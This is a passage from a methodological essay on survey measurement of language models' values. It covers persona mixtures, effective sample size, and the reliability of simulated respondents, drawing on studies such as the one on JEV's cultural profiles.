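If a model chooses answers purely by their position, the mean of its answers across the printed order and the reverse order is always 3.5, which a reader could easily mistake for a moderate opinion.

The mean over contexts of real use weights each kind of conversation by how often users have it. Suppose the default assistant, which averages 5, answers in 80% of conversations, but in the other 20%, which are about grief or machine consciousness, the model drifts to the persona that averages 2. The mean is then 4.4. If those conversations are longer and contain 40% of all messages, weighting by message lowers the mean to 3.8. Which weighting to use depends on whether the researcher wants to describe the typical conversation or the typical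 reply.

Fleeson's account of a trait as a distribution of states requires this estimand, so it matters most if we treat the model as one respondent. But a company that only wants to know what its users will encounter can use it whichever view is correct, as long as the ratings predict something about the model's ordinary replies.

Finally, she can average over personas:

M = Σₖ wₖ × mₖ

where mₖ is persona k's average and wₖ is the weight she gives it. Only the population view makes this an average over respondents. On the one-respondent view, it averages several performances by the same actor. She has to supply the weights herself, as in silicon sampling, so that they match the population she wants to describe.

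| Weights on the personas averaging 2, 3, 5 and 6 | Mean |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.0 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 3.3 |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 4.7 |

With equal weights, the mean is 4, which none of the four personas typically answers. In the other rows, the mean differs from this by up to 0.7 points in either direction, although the model and every persona's answers stay the same. If two research teams report 3.3 and 4.7 for the same model, they may disagree only about whom to include.

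The default assistant and one persona both average 5, but this doesn't show that they are alike, because a mixture of one quarter the first persona and three quarters the last also averages 5. A single item can't distinguish these cases, but a whole profile of values can, because the same weights must give the mixture's average on every value.

### Where JEV's default lies

*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) provides data that allow this comparison. It studies JEV, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Given a question with fixed options, JEV returns a probability for each option instead of generating text, so a researcher can calculate the expected answer directly.

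Asseri and Asseri used the Values Survey Module 2013, a questionnaire for comparing national cultures. Its 24 items have five-point scales and yield scores on six dimensions: power distance (acceptance of unequal power), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. JEV answered in English and Arabic, as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas and with no persona. Each persona had a country, and some also had a gender, an age group or both. The Saudi and American sets differed only in nationality. Every question was put to JEV in eight formats, 30 times in each, which produced 288,000 answers. Repeated answers were nearly identical, so the interesting differences are between prompts.

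A profile of six scores is a point in six-dimensional space. In the main format, in English, JEV's default profile was 61.5 points from the average of its American personas and 111.0 points from the average of its Saudi personas. The default was also 61.0 points from the line joining the two averages, which is 100.3 points long, so its being closer to the American average doesn't show that JEV answers like an American by default.

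The dimension scores are sums and differences of average answers, so mixing two groups' answers mixes their scores in the same proportion. Any mixture of the average American and the average Saudi persona therefore lies on the line between them. The closest mixture, about 92% American and 8% Saudi, is still 61 points from the model's default. The default isn't a typical American persona either, since its distance from the American average is more than half the distance between the American and Saudi averages.

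This comparison uses group averages, but the personas within each group also differ. The older and younger Saudi personas' scores were a combined distance of at least 124 points apart, and the Americans' scores differed by a similar amount. A young or old American persona could therefore also be about 60 points from the American average. The default might resemble one of these age groups, or an uneven mixture of all 24 personas, without being close to either nationality's average.

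It also matters how a researcher leaves out the persona. The main format listed the respondent as "not described" and asked JEV to answer as that respondent, which reads more like a request to guess a stranger's answers than a question to JEV itself. With a chat-style format that only told JEV to answer the question, the default was 46.5 points from the American average and 150.4 from the Saudi one. It was still 36.3 points off the line through the two averages, and the nearest point on that line lay beyond the American average, where a mixture would need a negative weight for the Saudis.

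In 15 of the 16 combinations of format and language, the default was closer to the American average than to the Saudi one. The exception was a question in Arabic about which answer an undescribed respondent would choose, where JEV's answer was 50.1 points from the American average and 48.3 from the Saudi one. Perhaps an undescribed respondent in an Arabic survey is more likely to be Saudi, but the other formats in Arabic didn't have this effect.

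Naming a nationality moved JEV's answers broadly in the right direction. Asseri and Asseri compared the difference between its Saudi and American personas with the difference between the two countries' published scores. Along the direction of the published difference, the personas differed by 87% as much as the countries in English and 62% as much in Arabic. The personas also differed in ways the countries don't, so the overall error was about 60% of the published difference in both languages. The largest error was on long-term orientation, where Saudi Arabia scores 10 points higher than the United States but JEV's Saudi personas scored 33 points lower than its American ones. The published scores come from unmatched samples and different years, so they are only a rough benchmark.

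The Arabic results also give a reason not to treat translations as equivalent wordings. One item is the statement that an organisation's rules should not be broken. In English, JEV's Saudi personas agreed with it more strongly than its American ones, by 0.54 points on the five-point scale. In Arabic, the difference was 0.06. Averaging over the two languages gives 0.30, which doesn't match the result in either.

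JEV is an unusual model, and nothing suggests that it has the kind of assistant character that post-training gives a chatbot. Its default may therefore be a poor guide to ChatGPT's or Claude's. But it does show that if a model's answers are closer to one group's average than to another's, that is weak evidence that the model answers as a member of the closer group.

### Who the personas are

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) describes a real population's answers as a weighted mixture over kinds of people, which has the same form as the mixture over personas. In a simulation, the researcher's persona descriptions stand in for the people, and the model's answers stand in for theirs. The average can be wrong because the mix of personas doesn't match the population, or because the model's answers for a persona differ from those of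 the people it represents.

In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how they made the personas. The simplest had an age, sex, race and state, sampled from census data for 1,000 simulated people per US state. They then made three more elaborate versions. In one, a language model added facts such as income and occupation. In another, it also added subjective details such as hobbies and political views. In the last, it wrote a free-form description based on the original demographics. They produced about a million personas with six open models and asked how each persona would vote.

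When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered for them, the census personas came closest to the real result of the 2024 presidential election. The more detail the model added to the personas, the further the vote shifted towards the Democrats, who won every state with the free-form personas. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted left, as did simulations in which one model answered for personas that another had written. Outside elections, personas with more model-written detail more often preferred an expensive green car to a cheaper polluting one, a liberal arts degree to a technical one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

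A 32-year-old Hispanic woman in Texas could hold almost any political opinion. When a model adds details about her, it narrows the description to one of the many women who fit it, and those details determine who is in the simulated population. Li and colleagues found that descriptions became more positive as the model wrote more of them, with words like "love", "proud" and "community" common and hardship largely missing. They suggest that this cheerful, emotional tone shifts the answers to the left. That may be part of the explanation, but some of the personas also stated a political affiliation, so the model that wrote them had already largely determined how they would vote.

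The models in this study are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may not drift as far. But extra detail in a persona still affects answers in 2026, even when researchers write it themselves. The Saudi–American difference in JEV's English answers was 96% as large as the published difference when the persona stated only a country, but 85% when it also stated a gender and an age group. In Arabic, the figure fell from 81% to 57%. Adding realistic detail to every persona may therefore shrink the national difference a researcher wants to measure.

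Even with correct personas, the average can be wrong, because the model still has to answer for them. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) gives a reason to expect errors in those answers. Suppose a fraction pᵢ of a group holds opinion i, and a model that gives answer i with probability qᵢ is rewarded whenever it matches a randomly chosen member. Its chance of a match is Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ, which can't exceed the share of the group holding the most common opinion. The model reaches this maximum by always giving that opinion, so minority opinions disappear from its answers.

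A model that gives each group's majority answer can get the overall average right while getting every group wrong. If 60% of one group and 40% of another of the same size would say yes, the true average is 50%. The model produces 100% and 0%, which also average 50%, so a researcher who checks only the overall average would trust the simulation. If the true figures are instead 60% and 70%, the average should be 65%, but the model produces 100%. Li, Li and Qiu ask for accuracy at every level, from the whole population down to narrow groups, and found that GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models lacked it on abortion and immigration.

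This argument is stronger for post-training that rewards one preferred answer than for pre-training. Pre-training scores a model on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A model gets the best expected score by matching its probabilities to the true frequencies, so dropping minority answers would lower its expected score. The argument also applies to greedy decoding from any model, however it was trained.

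### How many judges one answer is worth

Some researchers think a model's single answer may already be an average, because its training text contains the judgments of many people. Trott (2024, *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*) measured how many people that average would have to include. He had GPT-4 rate English words on how concrete they are, how positive they are, and how much they sound like what they mean. It also rated how closely two uses of an ambiguous word are related, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". He used a 2023 version of GPT-4 at temperature 0, so he had one rating per item.

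He compared GPT-4's ratings with published averages from earlier human studies. He then recruited new participants, averaged the ratings of one, two, three or more of them, and found the smallest group whose average correlated better with the published figures than GPT-4's ratings did. That group had two people for relatedness, three for concreteness, five to eight for sound and meaning (depending on the statistic), and 11 for positivity. On concreteness, GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.80 with the published ones, compared with 0.67 for an individual participant.

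Trott concludes tentatively that GPT-4 reflects the judgment of more than one person, though not of a very large crowd. But one good judge could produce the same result. A careful dictionary editor, for example, might match the published average word ratings better than several hurried volunteers would. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* similarly reports that general-purpose models predicted these correlations better than most individual experts did, but not as well as the experts' median. A specialised system trained on personality data outperformed the general-purpose models. Its advantage came from better information about the task, which a system can have without representing more people.

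Trott's test also measures correlation, which doesn't change if a model rates every word one point too high. A model could therefore match 11 judges on this test and still give a badly wrong average for a value survey, where the level of the average matters.

A model that matches a crowd's average exactly still differs from the crowd. Suppose the four personas in the worked example were real people, and a model answered 4 every time. It would match their average, but its answers wouldn't show that two of them rate success low and two rate it high, or what separates them. Asking the model again at temperature 0 would return another 4, without the new information a fifth person would add. Trott similarly argues that an average hides the variation within a sample and may not be a coherent statistic when the sample contains distinct populations. He thinks it is as important to ask which people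 a model represents as how many.

His combinations of human and model ratings show why the weight of the model's answer matters. When he gave GPT-4's concreteness rating the same weight as the mean of a human sample, the average beat human ratings alone for samples of fewer than six people. With more people, half the weight was too much for GPT-4. Counting GPT-4 as one more participant avoided this problem. For positivity, where GPT-4 was worth 11 people, giving it half the weight worked better.

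Huang and colleagues have since asked a similar question about eight models, including GPT-5 mini, which is newer than GPT-4. They had the models answer survey questions as simulated people, using questions with known human answers. They then looked for the largest number of simulated answers a researcher could use before the margin of error became too narrow to include the human average. If 40% of people say yes and 60% of simulated people do, the margin of error from a handful of simulated answers is wide enough to include 40%. A thousand answers would give a precise estimate of 60%, because more answers reduce the random error but not the bias.

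Huang and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o is worth about 58 people on opinion questions from Pew surveys, the highest figure among the eight models they tested. GPT-5 mini, the newest, ranked below even GPT-3.5 Turbo. On school mathematics questions, every model was worth about 20 pupils or fewer. Huang and colleagues picture a model as a call centre with that many people inside, where a randomly chosen person answers each question. But their calculation depends only on how close the simulated averages are to the human ones. A model that answered yes with the right probability on each question, with no connection between its answers, would get the same figure without simulating any individual people.

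Using many models doesn't solve the problem of representation either, because they give so many of the same answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared what 105 models and a sample of American students named when asked for a member of a category, such as a fruit. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of people's first responses. When each model had one vote, the most common answer was the same for models and people in only 5 of 14 categories. Orange made up 14% of people's first answers for a fruit but only 3 of the models' 828. Nearly all the models' votes went to answers that people had also given, but in very different proportions.

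## What variance among a model's answers means, and how many respondents it is worth

The four personas in the worked example average 2, 3, 5 and 6 on the success item. If the researcher runs each one 25 times, she gets 100 answers. These answers vary because the personas differ and because each persona's answers change from run to run. They could count as 100 respondents, four or one, depending on how she treats each kind of variation.

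### The parts of a score

A standard method is to write every rating as a sum. For persona k answering item i in context c,

rating = μ + P(k) + C(c) + I(i) + PC(k, c) + PI(k, i) + CI(c, i) + e

The context is everything in the prompt, such as an earlier conversation or the order of the options, except the persona's description and the item. The grand mean μ is the average of all the ratings. P(k) is how far persona k's average rating is above or below μ, and C(c) and I(i) are the same for contexts and items. The terms with two letters are interactions. For example, PI(k, i) is positive if Gandalf rates the item about protecting nature higher than you would expect from his other ratings and the other personas' ratings of that item. The remainder, e, is mostly random variation between runs. If the terms are independent, the variance of the ratings is the sum of the terms' variances.

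The arithmetic is the same whatever a model is, but the meaning of each part changes:

| Source of variation | If the model is one respondent | If the model is a population |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The assistant's own priorities | What the simulated people agree on |
| Personas | A change of role | Some respondents rate everything higher than others do |
| Persona and item together | The priorities each role calls for | Real differences in priorities |
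| Contexts, alone or with items | Mood, or error if the context shouldn't matter | A pressure on everyone, or a change in who is answering |
| Persona and context together | Some roles are harder to keep up in some conversations | Some respondents are more easily swayed than others |
| Runs | Measurement error | A respondent's inconsistency or, if the prompt names no persona, differences between respondents |

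The last row matters for the simplest design, in which a researcher repeats one prompt without a persona, so all the variation in her data is between runs. If the model is one respondent, she should average the runs. If each run draws a new persona from the mixture, averaging discards differences she might have wanted to study. On the view that nobody is answering, every component of the variance is an effect of the prompt or the sampling software, not a difference in anyone's values.

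Schwartz's centring subtracts each respondent's average rating, which removes P(k) and leaves the persona's priorities in PI(k, i). Large differences between personas in the raw ratings may therefore mean only that some personas agree with everything. The worked example has only one item, so it can't separate P(k) from PI(k, i), and its variance between personas includes both.

### A hundred runs from four personas

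The four averages lie 2, 1, 1 and 2 points from their mean of 4, so the between-persona variance is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. Suppose that each persona's own answers have a variance of 0.5. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between personas:

ICC = 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.5) = 0.83

Psychologists also treat this ratio as a measure of reliability. Here it measures how well one run of a persona predicts the next, and at 0.83 a second run adds little new information.

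The design effect turns this into a number of respondents. Survey statisticians use it when they interview several people from the same neighbourhood, whose answers tend to be alike. With n runs per persona,

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ICC

For 25 runs per persona, this is 1 + 24 × 0.83, or about 21, which gives an effective sample size of 100 / 21, or about 4.8. The 100 runs are therefore worth fewer than five independent ones for a claim about personas in general, if these four are treated as a random sample. The effective sample size is a little above four because averaging 25 runs removes nearly all the noise from a persona's score, whereas a single run from a new persona would include it. Even with a million runs per persona, the effective sample size would still be about 4.8, so five new personas with one run each would be worth more.

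If the researcher ignores the clustering, her 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 3.7 to 4.3. If she instead treats the four persona averages as her data, the interval runs from 1.1 to beyond the top of the scale, so she has learned almost nothing about personas in general.

The same runs can be fully independent for a different claim. Suppose she wants to know only how the model answers with the prompt for the persona that averages 5. Each of its 25 runs starts from a fresh context, so given that prompt they are independent draws, and the standard error of their average is √(0.5 / 25) = 0.14. Likewise, 100 runs of a prompt without a persona are independent for a claim about that prompt alone, even if each run draws a different persona from the mixture.

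If she cares only about these four personas, perhaps because they are the characters in a game, her 100 runs give their average with a standard error of 0.07. The standard error is 0.79 if she wants the average for personas in general.

The researcher's choices partly determine the intraclass correlation. At temperature 0, each persona repeats its most likely answer, so the within-persona variance falls to zero and the correlation rises to 1. The 100 runs then count as four respondents. If she instead drops the two most extreme personas, the between-persona variance falls to 1 and the correlation falls to 0.67. A published value therefore describes a set of personas at a given temperature and shouldn't be quoted as a property of the model.

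The same problem applies to the one-respondent view, because its claims also cover more than one prompt. Suppose a researcher gives the default assistant the success item 20 times after each of five conversations, and the variance of its answers is 0.4 between conversations and 0.1 within them. The intraclass correlation is then 0.8 and the design effect is 16.2. For a claim about how the assistant answers across conversations, her 100 runs are therefore worth about six independent ones.

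### Counting the same thing many times

A researcher who measures each of four fish 25 times has 100 measurements but only four fish. Ecologists use Stuart Hurlbert's term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of analysing such data as if each measurement came from a different fish. *GYROval*, which surveys value tests for models and introduces its own, reviews how the problem arises with language models. It cites Miller's warning that several answers to the same question are not independent draws, and his advice to compute standard errors from the average for each question.

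Correlation among answers isn't enough to determine what the unit should be. *GYROval* also cites Abadie and colleagues, who argue that the need to adjust for clustering depends on how the researcher sampled the cases or assigned the treatments. This fits the worked example, where the correlation within personas was 0.83 throughout but mattered only when the four personas were used to represent other personas.

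Lin, who doubts that a model is either a participant or a population, makes a similar point in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026), a guide for researchers. Lin distinguishes the unit of observation, a single response to a single item, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing the researcher independently samples or manipulates. In a comparison of several models, the experimental unit is the model. Lin asks researchers to choose the unit before they collect data and to report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation.

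With those two numbers, a reader can work out the effective sample size. For example, in *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had models answer a questionnaire as 30 employees, 20 times each. The median intraclass correlation across models was 0.87, so for a claim about employees in general, a typical model's 600 questionnaires were worth about 34 independent ones. At the lowest correlation, 0.52, they were worth 55. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the repeats to check stability, and their main results have one questionnaire per employee, so they didn't overstate their sample size in this way.

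Other studies come closer to it. For example, Kovač and colleagues used arrangements of the answer options in place of participants, and Aher and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of names.

Even when applied correctly, the usual corrections for clustering underestimate uncertainty if there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb from Cameron and Miller that they need about 50. It calculates that studies of 11 to 20 models, a common size, will report a difference that isn't there in 8 to 12% of tests with a nominal error rate of 5%. The Tolkien experiment has 60 characters, which is enough by this rule, but only five conversation topics. Shao and colleagues' test with nine models doesn't rely on these corrections.

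Running the same prompt more times usually adds little precision. The error that each variance component adds to an average shrinks only with the number of levels sampled for that component, so extra runs reduce run-to-run noise but not the error from differences between prompts. *GYROval* reports a calculation by Žatuchin in which going from 1 run to 20 raised the generalisability coefficient, a measure of how well the scores would hold up under new conditions, from 0.347 to 0.365. The budget would be better spent on more personas, wordings or conversations, depending on which of them the claim is about.

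Adding personas also has a limit, because they all come from the same model. If every simulated person knows aluminium's melting point to the degree, that shared knowledge is part of μ, and averaging over more personas won't remove it.

### How widely simulated people spread

Researchers who use a model as a population also need the personas to differ by about as much as people do. Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that model-generated answers vary less than human ones. According to Lin, when Bisbee's team put the model's statistics into a standard formula for planning a study, it produced a sample size that was a small fraction of the usual number of participants.

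The error grows quickly because the required number of participants depends on the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed four datasets in which models had answered as particular people. In one dataset, the standard deviation of the simulated answers to the typical item was 0.63 times that of the human answers. Someone who used those simulated answers to plan a human study would recruit about 40% of the people they needed.

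The ratio was 0.58 and 0.49 in two of the other datasets, and 0.99 in the fourth, which Argyle and colleagues made with GPT-3. Only four items in the fourth dataset were suitable, however. GPT-3 hadn't had a chatbot's post-training, so the higher ratio fits Kang's argument that post-training suppresses the variety in a base model's answers.

A low total variance could mean that the personas are too alike or that each one is too consistent. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) separated these possibilities by collecting two answers from every simulated individual. Each answer gave the colour that goes best with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", for 199 words, and the distance between colours was measured on a scale based on human perception. Two answers from the same individual should be closer together than two answers from different individuals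 if the individuals differ, but equally far apart if they all share one set of associations.

This is the intraclass correlation in another form. In the worked example, the squared difference between two runs of the same persona averages 2 × 0.5 = 1, while for two personas drawn at random from the wider population it averages 2 × 3 = 6. Murthy and colleagues averaged the gap between the two distances over all the words. People scored 15.82, and every model scored far lower.

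In a second task, the models chose which of two things was more like a third, for instance whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. People disagree somewhat about animals and much more about politicians. A statistical model put the probability that a group of people held more than one concept of each word at 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The simulated populations mostly fell well below both figures, and they generally disagreed no more about politicians than about animals.

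Murthy and colleagues tried to make the answers more varied by raising the temperature, adding a demographic persona, or putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question. The irrelevant text increased variety more than the personas or the temperature did. Scrambled text doesn't describe anyone, so variance between prompts can't be assumed to reflect differences between people. It is evidence of different respondents only if it follows the prompts' descriptions of them.

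Models trained on human or AI preferences usually varied less than matching models without that training. All the models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't describe today's chatbots. Comparing two answers from the same individual with answers from different individuals is still useful, but few newer studies of spread collect the repeated answers this requires.

### A baseline with no language model

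Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 37 newer models, released between late 2024 and mid-2026. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees, who answered 68 items about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. They gave each model 11 facts about each of 100 of these employees, such as age, job and sector, and asked it to complete the questionnaire as that person. They then scored each simulated sample from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the human one. The score covers the distribution of answers to each item, the correlations between items, the scales' reliability, a chain of effects from attitudes through engagement to performance, and differences between demographic groups.

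For comparison, they used a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that involves no language model. It records how often people chose each answer and how strongly the items correlate, then draws random answer sheets with the same properties. They fitted it to the 163 employees whom the models hadn't simulated:

| Source of the 100 answer sheets | Score |
|---|---|
| The real answers of the 100 employees | 0.886 |
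| Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 | 0.824 |
| Best language model (MiniMax M3) | 0.814 |
| Average of the language models' answers | 0.560 |

The comparison favored the copula, which used 163 people's answers to the same questionnaire, while the models used none. A language model that does as well as the copula could therefore be useful to a researcher with no human data. But the copula generates answer sheets without simulating the people who might have filled them in, so only matching it is no evidence that a model simulates individuals. The ranking also depends on how much weight each part of the score gets. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave more weight to the chain of effects and the group differences, the best model scored higher than the copula.

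The real answers had an advantage too, since the 100 employees were among the 263 people whose answers were used as the standard. When the researchers instead scored 53 people against the rest of the human sample, the result was 0.825, hardly different from the copula's, so the score doesn't distinguish the best model from real people very well.

Given one real and one simulated respondent picked at random, a classifier would rate the simulated one as more artificial 99% of the time for the typical model. With the copula's answer sheets, it did no better than guessing. A single simulated employee's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.79 across the items, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. The simulated employees' answers were also too coherent. In the models' data, 67% of subscale pairs failed a standard test of whether the two subscales measure different things, compared with 33%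 in the data from people.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may form one general impression from a profile, such as "hardworking", and apply it to everything. This would raise or lower the persona's scores on all items together, but leave too little of its own pattern across them. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, it is a serious problem for a survey of values, which sets out to measure that pattern.

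The average over models did worse than any single model because it removed the differences between employees on which the links between their attitudes and performance depended. Averaging is still a good way to find out what a group of judges thinks of one question.

### Why richer personas fail to reproduce individuals

Telling the model more about each person helps little, and Ahn and colleagues explain why by splitting human answers into parts. The first part is the item mean, people's average answer to a question. A model that has learned what people usually say can predict this mean without knowing anything about the person it is simulating, and the prediction will often be close to that person's answer. Ahn and colleagues therefore used the item mean as a baseline, predicting each participant's answer from the average of other participants' answers. This baseline was more accurate than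 the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

They then asked how well the models predicted each person's deviation from the item mean. The squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations was between 1.8 and 10.8%. Some of the rest could be noise, which no model can predict. To find out how much, they used 49 questions that the same 2,057 or so Americans had answered twice, about four weeks apart:

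| Part of people's deviations from the item mean | Share of variance | Share the language model recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The person's general tendency to answer high or low | 6.4% | About a third |
| The person's stable response to particular items | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| Noise, meaning what changed between occasions | 38.8% | None possible |

The middle row is the human counterpart of PI(k, i) and is more than eight times as large as the first row. People's earlier answers to the same questions accounted for 58% of it, so much of it is predictable.

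In a related set of studies, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.1% of the variance in the deviations with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with a long record of each person's answers to earlier surveys. With the full record, GPT-5, DeepSeek and two versions of Gemini did worse than GPT-4.1. A persona describes a person's general traits, but most of what distinguishes her is specific to the question. For example, you can't infer whether a woman likes jazz from the fact that she is 45, agreeable and careful with money.

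The results for different topics support this. On questions about whether participants supported a policy, the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance from people's responses to particular items. On the remaining questions it recovered only 0.4 points, although stable differences between people were nearly as large. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the personas lacked the relevant facts or the model failed to use them. Both are probably true to some extent. A simple regression on the same records explained about twice as much as GPT-4.1, so the records held information that the model missed. But the regression had also learned from other participants' answers to each question.

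Simulated answers can have a realistic spread without matching what each person would say. If you shuffled the answers to each item among the personas, the item's average and variance would stay the same, but the answers would no longer be matched to the right personas. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the variance it recovered from people's responses to particular items fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

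These results are strong evidence against using a persona in place of a specific person, but weaker evidence against the population view, which doesn't require its characters to match real individuals. Like Petrov and colleagues' results, they also suggest that a persona made from demographic facts doesn't specify most of a person's priorities.

### How many simulated answers to use

The effective sample size of 4.8 describes how precisely a researcher knows the average over simulated people. If she wants the average over real people, she also has to allow for the difference between the two. Huang and colleagues do this by limiting the number of simulated answers she uses. Their method has six steps:

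1. Collect questions similar to the new one for which human answers already exist.
2. Have the model answer each of these many times, as a newly drawn simulated person each time.
3. For each question and each number k, compute a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers.
4. Count how often the interval with k answers misses the human average.
5. Choose the largest k at which the share of misses is no more than half the error rate she will accept, provided that this is also true of every smaller k.
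6. Generate k answers to the new question and report their interval.

For yes/no questions, the interval in the third step is

simulated average ± z × s × √(C / k)

where s is the standard deviation of the simulated answers, z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and C is a number above 1 that widens the interval. Without C, any difference between the simulated and human averages would bring the coverage below 95%, however many answers she used.

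The fifth step halves the allowed error rate because the human averages also come from samples. When an interval misses the true population figure, the human sample's average falls on the side of that figure away from the interval about half the time, so the interval misses the average too. She therefore sees at least about half of the real misses. If she sees a miss rate of no more than 2.5%, the real rate should be no more than about 5%.

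Huang and colleagues prove that the final interval contains the true human average with a probability of at least about 1 − α − √(2 / m), where α is the accepted error rate and m is the number of questions with known answers. The last term allows for the limited number of questions used to test the method. They used 231 Pew questions, so when the target is 95%, the guaranteed probability is about 86%. On questions they had held back, the intervals missed the true average at about the intended rate or less often.

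The guarantee holds for any model, because a bad one gets a small k and a wide interval. But it holds only on average over questions like the ones in the first step, so it may fail for a question on which the model is unusually wrong. A researcher who calibrates the method on opinions about taxes can't rely on the guarantee for opinions about religion.

To see why k measures a model's worth in people, suppose that Huang and colleagues' imaginary call centre holds κ real people picked at random. With enough queries, the researcher learns their average exactly. It will still differ from the population's average, by no more than 1.96 × s / √κ on 95% of questions. Her interval extends 1.96 × s × √(C / k) on either side, so it is just wide enough when

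C / k = 1 / κ, or k / C = κ

Dividing the chosen k by C therefore gives the number of people in the call centre. C must be large so that small random shifts in the interval's centre don't matter.

In the earlier example, 60% of simulated people and 40% of real people say yes to a question. That gap of 20 percentage points is the margin of error for a sample of about 23 people. If the model's gaps were smaller than this on 19 out of 20 questions, the model would be worth about 23 people.

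The estimate that GPT-4o is worth about 58 people on Pew's opinion questions can't be taken as literally as this argument suggests. The proof is for yes/no answers, but those questions had five ordered answers, which Huang and colleagues scored from −1 to 1. They also set C at only 2 and used a more cautious formula for the interval. At the 116 answers that correspond to 58 people, that formula gives a margin of more than 0.35 on either side, even if the simulated answers hardly vary. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.6, a real sample of 58 would usually come within about 0.15 of the true average. The estimate therefore probably overstates how many people GPT-4o is worth, and is more useful for comparing models tested with the same procedure.

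The method also requires a new simulated person for every answer. If a researcher produced her 116 answers by running four personas 29 times each, the answers would not be independent draws from the simulated population. Her interval would be too narrow for the average over simulated people, regardless of how much they differ from real people.

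## What test-retest results mean

In *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968), the psychometricians Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain so he forgets the question, and asks him again. Mr Brown isn't sure what he thinks, so he says yes on some rounds and no on others. He can't try to match his earlier answers because he doesn't remember them, so the proportion of yeses after many rounds shows how far he leans towards yes.

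Lord and Novick define a person's true score as the average over endless repetitions of this kind. Any single score is then

X = T + E

where T is the true score and E is the error, the amount by which this one score misses the average. The errors average zero by definition. A true score belongs to a particular person taking a particular test in particular circumstances, and nothing in his mind has to correspond to it. A loaded die has a true score too, since its throws have an average.

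Psychologists can't erase people's memories of their earlier answers, so they wait a few weeks and hope that people have forgotten their answers without changing their minds. Researchers can come much closer to Lazarsfeld's thought experiment with a language model, because each fresh context starts with the same weights and no trace of earlier answers. Running one prompt 100 times is like asking Mr Brown the same question 100 times and erasing his memory after each answer. If a researcher can see the model's probabilities, she can directly calculate the true score, which is the mean for one context, μ(c).

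The researcher still has to decide whose true score she is estimating. If the model is a population, a fresh context may replace the respondent as well as erase the respondent's memory, so that the average describes the population. If nobody is answering, the prompt has a true score only in the sense that a die has one, as the average result over many repetitions.

### Why one respondent has no retest correlation

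Test-retest reliability is usually a correlation. Psychologists give a group the same test twice and check whether those who scored high the first time also scored high the second time. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the expected correlation is

r = (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + error variance)

where the true scores vary between respondents. With a single respondent they don't vary at all, and one pair of scores has no correlation. Extra runs don't help. A researcher with 50 runs from Monday and 50 from Friday could pair the first with the first and the second with the second, but the pairing is arbitrary. She should expect a correlation of about zero even if the model hasn't changed.

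A single respondent can still show absolute change, such as a fall from 4.4 to 4.1 on achievement. It can also show ipsative stability, which means that it ranks several values in the same order each time. To measure this, researchers correlate the test and retest scores across values instead of across people.

The four personas in the worked example do have a retest correlation. The variance is 2.5 between the personas' averages and 0.5 between runs of the same persona, so one answer from each persona on Monday should correlate at 0.83 with one answer from each on Friday. The design effect used the same 0.83 to show that 100 runs were worth fewer than five respondents. Averages of 25 runs per persona would correlate at 0.99.

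The coefficient doesn't reflect a shift that all the personas share. It would stay at 0.83 if every persona's average dropped by a full point between Monday and Friday. It also describes the personas as a group, and might not describe any one of them. If one persona's answers had a variance of 2 and the other three never varied, the error variance would still average 0.5 and the correlation would still be 0.83.

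Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that a variable such as extraversion can explain how people's answers differ without explaining what happens inside any of them. To reach a conclusion about one person, a psychologist has to study that person over time or assume that the processes within each person have the same structure as the differences between people. Likewise, if 60 simulated characters keep their rank order on benevolence when retested, benevolence distinguishes the characters, but it doesn't follow that a level of benevolence inside each simulation produces its answers.

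### Agreement at temperature 0

The easiest way to get a high retest result is to take the model's most likely answer every time. Lin points out that temperature 0, which does this, gives nearly perfect consistency, and that the settings with the highest reliability may be the least typical of ordinary use.

Agreement between runs at temperature 0 doesn't show how strongly a model favors an answer. In the invented probabilities used earlier to illustrate temperature, the most likely answer to the success item was 4, with a probability of 38%. Two runs would agree 26% of the time at temperature 1 and always at temperature 0. If the model gave 4 a probability of 99% instead, two runs at temperature 0 would still always agree.

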